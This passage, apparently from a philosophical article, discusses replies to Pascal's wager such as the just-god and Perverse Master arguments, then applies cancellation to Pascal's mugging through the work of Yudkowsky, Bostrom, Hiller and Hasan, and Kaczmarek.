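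A more serious objection is that the table treats belief and conduct as unrelated. Many believers think that religion makes people better, and many atheists think that it makes them worse. If the just god has a 0.20 probability of existing, and 80% of believers and 70% of unbelievers live well enough to satisfy him, a believer has a 0.16 chance of the reward and an unbeliever 0.14. Belief is then the better bet even without Pascal's God. If the percentages are reversed and Pascal's God rewards all believers, good or bad, the believer's chance is 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.15, and the unbeliever's is 0.16. A just god can therefore outweigh Pascal's God, but only if unbelief makes people more likely to live well.

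In *Reversing Pascal*, Saul Smilansky (2022) comes close to defending that condition. He is puzzled that many people who claim to believe in divine punishment repeatedly commit adultery or cheat their customers. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, yet these believers do wrong even though they supposedly think God is always watching. Smilansky concludes that many of them believe weakly or not at all, and that a religious life increases the risk of hypocrisy and self-deception. He argues that a God who cared deeply about morality would punish religious wrongdoers more severely than secular ones, so the secular life is the safer bet.

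In *Religion, hypocrisy, and betting on secularity*, Lebens and Statman (2023) reply that the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam also cares about worship. They add that someone who became secular only to escape punishment would be a hypocrite too. Their best objection is that Smilansky has too little evidence that believers are more hypocritical than unbelievers. He mentions the high proportion of believers in American prisons, but some prisoners may have found religion after their arrest, and many may have broken the law only once or twice. Without better evidence, the effect of belief on conduct could favour either side.

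### Earlier versions

The idea that a god would forgive honest unbelief is much older than the table. Diderot's *Entretien d’un philosophe avec la maréchale de …* (1776) is a dialogue between an unbeliever, Crudeli, and the devout wife of a marshal. When she asks what will happen if he is wrong, he tells her about a young Mexican who does not believe his grandmother's stories of a people across the sea. The young man falls asleep on a plank, drifts out and lands on the far shore, where he meets the old man who rules it. The old man forgives him for denying that the country and its ruler exist, because he can see that the denial was sincere. But he adds that the young man's other thoughts and actions were not all so innocent, takes him by the ear, and goes through the errors of his life.

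This is very close to the just-god argument, since the ruler excuses unbelief and judges conduct. But Diderot's ruler is gentler than the god in the table. Crudeli asks the marshal's wife whether she would drag the young man along the shore by his hair for all eternity, and she says no. She concludes that the simplest course is to behave as if the old man existed, even without believing in him.

Jefferson, in his *Letter to Peter Carr* (August 10, 1787), told his nephew to question even the existence of God because, if there is a God, "he must more approve the homage of reason, than that of blindfolded fear". Carr would be answerable for the "uprightness" of his decision, not its "rightness". Jefferson's God approves of honest enquiry whatever its result, so an honest believer does as well as an honest atheist. Jefferson does not say that good deeds earn salvation. He thought an atheist would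 find reasons for virtue in the pleasure of practising it and the love of other people, but he called belief in an approving God "a vast additional incitement". He therefore expected belief to affect conduct, contrary to the assumption behind the just-god table.

J. L. Mackie suggested that a god might prefer honest doubters, and atheists who follow the evidence, to "mercenary manipulators of their own understandings". This wording comes from a blog post, *L 3.3* (2010), which takes it from John Loftus. *L 3.3* answers that God can tell real faith from a desire to avoid hell. That defends sincere believers but not the people Mackie had in mind, who set out to believe because of the wager. For someone deciding whether to follow Pascal's advice, Mackie's god could restore the tie if he rewarded the honest doubter, rejected the calculating believer, and was as probable as Pascal's God.

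The best-known version is a saying attributed to the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. According to it, people should live a good life because just gods will welcome them for their virtues, however devout they have been, and unjust gods do not deserve worship. If there are no gods, their loved ones will remember their noble lives. Wójtowicz mentions Marcus Aurelius as a possible source of the atheist's wager, citing an online encyclopedia.

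The saying is not in the *Meditations*. The quotation site WIST (2012) lists it as spurious and calls the nearest passage, section 2.11, "a very poor match". The Greek text and translation in Sententiae Antiquae's *Marcus Aurelius, Meditations 2.11-12* bear this out. Marcus writes that death is nothing to fear if there are gods, and asks why he should live in a universe without them. He then states that they do exist and care about human beings. He does not compare virtue with devotion, and in the next section he remarks on how quickly memories disappear, which hardly fits the saying's consolation for unbelievers. The online discussion *Is the attribution of this quote to Marcus Aurelius correct?* (2011) traces the saying back only to February 2004, when someone used it as an internet forum signature.

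## The same reply applied to Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a vast but finite reward in return, which he is very unlikely to deliver. Expected utility seems to favour handing over the wallet, though hardly anyone thinks that is the right choice. Martin's argument suggests the reply that someone else might give the same reward to people who refuse. He published it in 1983, 24 years before the mugging had a name, and nobody seems to have explicitly applied it to the mugging, so the connection is an analogy.

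### The stranger's offer

In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger.

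Yudkowsky chose the number 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is enormous but takes only a few symbols to write. He was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes in the stranger's story grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was concerned about artificial intelligence, because a person would laugh at the threat but a program that maximised expected utility would act on the calculation. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with paying.

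In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet the next day, then ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that a promise of so much money is less credible. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having these powers and using them to keep any promise he makes that night.

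That answer leads Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and a one in 10 quadrillion chance of that reward is worth 100 expected days. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to him, so he expects to gain 99 days from the exchange.

Bostrom's Pascal admits that he has doubts about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that the powers on offer are "strictly finite". Several objections to the original wager therefore no longer apply. The calculation no longer contains ∞ − ∞. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay is worth 49.5 days, half as much as paying outright. A gamble can also be worth exactly as much as a lesser good, since a one in 10 quadrillion chance of 10 quadrillion days is worth one day, the same as the money in Pascal's wallet.

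The mugging requires utility to have no upper limit, and Bostrom's Pascal says that his has none. A person whose utility had a low enough limit could refuse. For everyone else, the many-gods objection is the obvious reply to try, since it does not depend on infinity.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue. Their Pascal first assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance of receiving *x* promised days at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the chance that the mugger promises exactly *x* days is 1 in 2ˣ. The mugger then introduces his boss, who guarantees that for any promise of *x* days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same.

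This defeats Pascal's formula. The 2ˣ colleagues offset the 1 in 2ˣ chance of the promise, so each possible value of *x* adds up to a millionth of a day to the offer's worth, and the total over all values has no limit. Dividing the total by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is far-fetched still leaves it without a limit. Pascal could switch to a formula that falls exponentially, but his only reason would be to save his wallet. Hiller and Hasan regard that as ad hoc and look for a reply that does not depend on finding the right formula.

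Their reply begins when another stranger steps out of the shadows and asks what might happen if Pascal refuses. One of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has already insisted that nobody should give a possible event a probability of zero. Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's keeping his promise. If he gives both the same probability, the table looks like this, with outcomes in days:

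| | The mugger rewards payment (1 in 10 quadrillion) | Someone rewards refusal (1 in 10 quadrillion) | Neither | Expected days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000 quadrillion − 1 | −1 | −1 | 99 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 quadrillion | 0 | 100 |

The two remote rewards are each worth 100 expected days, so they cancel out. Refusing is better by one day, the value of the wallet.

Hiller and Hasan attribute the mugger's success to salience. A possibility is salient in their sense when a person has included it in the calculation, whether or not he has thought about it individually. The mugger makes Pascal include a remote reward for paying, while Pascal leaves out equally remote rewards for refusing. His mistake is to compare a full list of the consequences of paying with an incomplete list of the consequences of refusing.

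Hiller and Hasan think that every remote reward for paying has a counterpart among the remote rewards for refusing that is equally likely, as far as Pascal can tell, so he can ignore both sets. For example, if Pascal pays, his wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might grow wings and land in his own. Hiller and Hasan do not claim that all bizarre events are equally probable. Pascal is tempted to say so, because he thinks anything that breaks the laws of nature has the same minimal probability, but some bizarre stories contain others as parts and must be less probable than those parts.

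This reply parallels Martin's argument, with a large finite reward in place of an infinite one. The unseen benefactor who rewards refusal plays the same role as the Perverse Master. Once the remote stakes cancel, the loss of the wallet is the remaining reason not to pay, just as the ordinary burdens of religion are Martin's remaining reason not to believe. In Yudkowsky's version, the rival would be a being who kills the 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the victim pays the five dollars.

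The just-god argument doesn't help Pascal against the mugger. The just god's counterpart would be a benefactor who gives Pascal the bliss whether or not he hands over his wallet. Like the just god, this benefactor adds the same amount to both options, so paying still comes out 99 days ahead. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal blurs this point when he imagines that everyone might keep their wallets "while still getting the rewards". That possibility gives him a reason to keep his wallet only if he is more likely to get the reward by keeping it than by paying.

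### Small probabilities that still count

Hiller and Hasan reject a simpler way to refuse the mugger, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Their example is a car journey, which slightly raises the risk of harm from climate change. The emissions also have a slight chance of doing good, but harm is more likely, so the two chances do not cancel out. They conclude that we have a reason to avoid frivolous drives, even if a drive to work is worth the risk.

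A rule that ignored chances because of their size alone would also depend on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose Pascal fears the mugger will knock him out. The chance that this happens exactly 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now is tiny, and so is the chance for every other instant. Someone who ignored each tiny chance would ignore the whole danger. Stepping back makes the attack less likely at every instant, and nothing makes it correspondingly more likely, so Pascal should step back. He may ignore the promised bliss because an opposing possibility offsets it, rather than because it is improbable.

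The student thesis *Pascal's Mugging as a challenge to Expected Utility Theory* takes a similar position. It accepts fanaticism, the view that an extremely unlikely but astronomically valuable option can be better than any ordinary one, and uses cancellation to avoid the conclusion that one should pay the mugger.

Dylan Balfour has argued that expected utility would require people to make every decision, even the most trivial, for the sake of humanity's long-term wellbeing. Hiller and Hasan answer that their reply lets people ignore a remote risk to future people only where that risk has an equal counterpart. They think at least some of Balfour's risks have one, but they do not argue for this.

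### How exact the balance must be

Yudkowsky had considered cancellation and did not think it solved the problem. He thought the original wager was easy to answer because there are so many possible gods, including a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. This god is the closest parallel to Martin's Perverse Master in the discussion of the mugging. Yudkowsky suggested that infinite rewards can easily be said to cancel because they are all the same size, whereas finite ones cancel only if the probabilities match.

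He was right about finite rewards but too generous about infinite ones, which do not cancel at all. In the mugging, as in the finite version of Martin's argument, a small mismatch is enough to upset the balance. Suppose that the chance of a reward for refusing is 1% lower than the chance of a reward for paying, and that both rewards grow while the probabilities stay the same:

| Days promised | Value of the chance if Pascal pays | Value of the chance if he refuses | Difference in expected days |
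|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 quadrillion | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| A thousand times more | 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| A million times more | 100,000,000 | 99,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the top row, the offer is still worth one expected day, the same as the wallet, so Pascal has no reason to prefer either choice. In the bottom row, it is worth a million expected days. With that reward, a mismatch of more than one part in 100 million makes paying the better choice. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky asked why an AI that calculated the two probabilities should find them equal, since they belong to different hypotheses.

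Hiller and Hasan concede that Pascal might have to accept the offer if the two sides were unequal. They allow that some of the possibilities may really be more likely than others, but maintain that Pascal himself has no reason to favour either side. As with Martin's two gods, having no reason to favour either side does not make them equal. Hiller and Hasan's reply works only if nothing in Pascal's evidence favours one side over the other.

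Making the rival reward larger does not help. In *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the mugger promises 10 quadrillion units of utility, and an imagined "anti-mugger" gives 100 quadrillion for refusing. But the mugger can raise his offer too, and the exchange can then go on indefinitely, like the one between Martin's believer and unbeliever. If inventing a larger reward were enough, one could also rule out any act. A person about to give to charity could imagine a demon who tortures everyone if he donates, and could always make the torture bad enough to outweigh the good.

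Pascal might instead insist that the probability that a promise will be kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky describes a problem with this view. Suppose a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and a person gives this a probability smaller than one in a googolplex. If the stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears, the person should apparently still believe the offer is bogus, because a probability low enough to neutralise every promise is also too low for ordinary evidence to raise it appreciably.

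### The mugger's word

The most obvious reason the two possibilities might not balance is that the mugger has made a promise, while nobody has promised Pascal anything for refusing. Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least a little in his favour. A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?* defends this view on the grounds that some philosophers regard testimony as a basic source of evidence. Since we cannot be certain that they are wrong, the commenter argues, we should give real testimony slightly more weight than testimony we have made up. Another commenter compares the mugger to an armed robber. The robber might intend to shoot only people who hand over their wallets, but it would be foolish to consider that as likely as his shooting people who refuse.

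The comparison with the robber is weak, because people know a lot about how robbers behave and nothing about Operators of the Seventh Dimension. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes a similar point. If the mugger is what he claims to be, he may not keep his word as human beings usually do. If he is an ordinary man, he has already told an outrageous lie to get money. This shows that his word is poor evidence, but with stakes this large even very poor evidence would be enough.

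Hiller and Hasan therefore argue that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against his claim. By Bayes' theorem, his request for a wallet supports his claim to have powers only if someone with powers would be more likely to make the request than someone without them. Suppose that one being in a million with such powers would ask a passer-by for his wallet, and that one ordinary person in a thousand would. The request then makes the powers about a thousand times less probable. Bostrom's mugger says he wants the money because Pascal's currency is worth a great deal in the Seventh Dimension. But he has also said that he can produce any finite amount of money, so it is hard to see why he needs ten livres.

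This is a good reason to distrust him, but it does not establish a balance. Bostrom's Pascal names his figure of one in 10 quadrillion after hearing the request and the claim, so the figure should already take both into account. The argument also compares a mugger who has powers with one who does not, but if no one has powers, neither paying nor refusing brings a reward. Pascal needs to know whether the mugger's speech fits better with a world where someone rewards payment or with one where someone rewards refusal. A being who wanted to reward payment would naturally announce it, while one who wanted to reward people for resisting fraud would need a fraudster, and fraudsters are common. It is not clear which consideration is stronger, or why they should be exactly equal.

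If the mugger's word counts against him, refusing becomes enormously better than paying, and the value of the wallet hardly matters. That gives the right answer in Bostrom's case but an implausible one in other cases. A short piece published alongside *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025) describes a stranger who threatens to create and kill 3↑↑↑3 people if Pascal takes a good apple from a tree in the park. If the remote possibilities cancel, Pascal should take an apple because he would enjoy it. But if the threat makes disaster even slightly more likely when he leaves the apples alone, he should take one even if they are rotten. A defender of cancellation therefore needs the mugger's word to have no net effect, and Hiller and Hasan's argument does not show that.

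### Replies that need no rival

Hiller and Hasan's article appeared online in November 2023 and in print in August 2025. No direct reply to it seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*, posted in October 2025, is about how small a probability or how large a value must be before a bet counts as a mugging. One option it discusses is to accept every bet with a positive expected utility. It cites claims that this leads to contradictions and, from other work, that avoiding it does too. On Hiller and Hasan's view, there is no such threshold, because even a tiny probability counts if nothing offsets it.

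In the undated manuscript *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek refuses the mugger because he thinks a rational person may ignore possibilities as outlandish as the one the mugger describes. His argument doesn't appeal to a rival reward or a minimum probability. He compares the mugger with a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for some pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would accept her offer and refuse the mugger's, even if both had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable but fits his understanding of how the world works, whereas magic from another dimension would force him to abandon that understanding.

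Cancellation gives the same verdict on the warlord, because nothing suggests that refusing her would get the medicine released. Kaczmarek's rule has the advantage of not requiring an exact balance, but it needs a test for which possibilities are outlandish. His first test measured only how much of a person's picture of the world would have to change, and it went wrong. Physicists hold rival theories of gravity that contradict one another about the laws of nature. Under that test, someone torn between two of them might be allowed to switch on a homemade device that would destroy the world if one of the theories were true. Kaczmarek therefore adds that a possibility is outlandish only if every theory that allows it is one the person scarcely believes.

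With that addition, probability matters again, but it is the probability of a whole theory of the world, not of a single event. The rule permits people to ignore the mugger but doesn't require them to, so Kaczmarek does not call it irrational to pay him. For someone who finds the supernatural as incredible as the Seventh Dimension, the same rule would answer Pascal's original wager without a Perverse Master.
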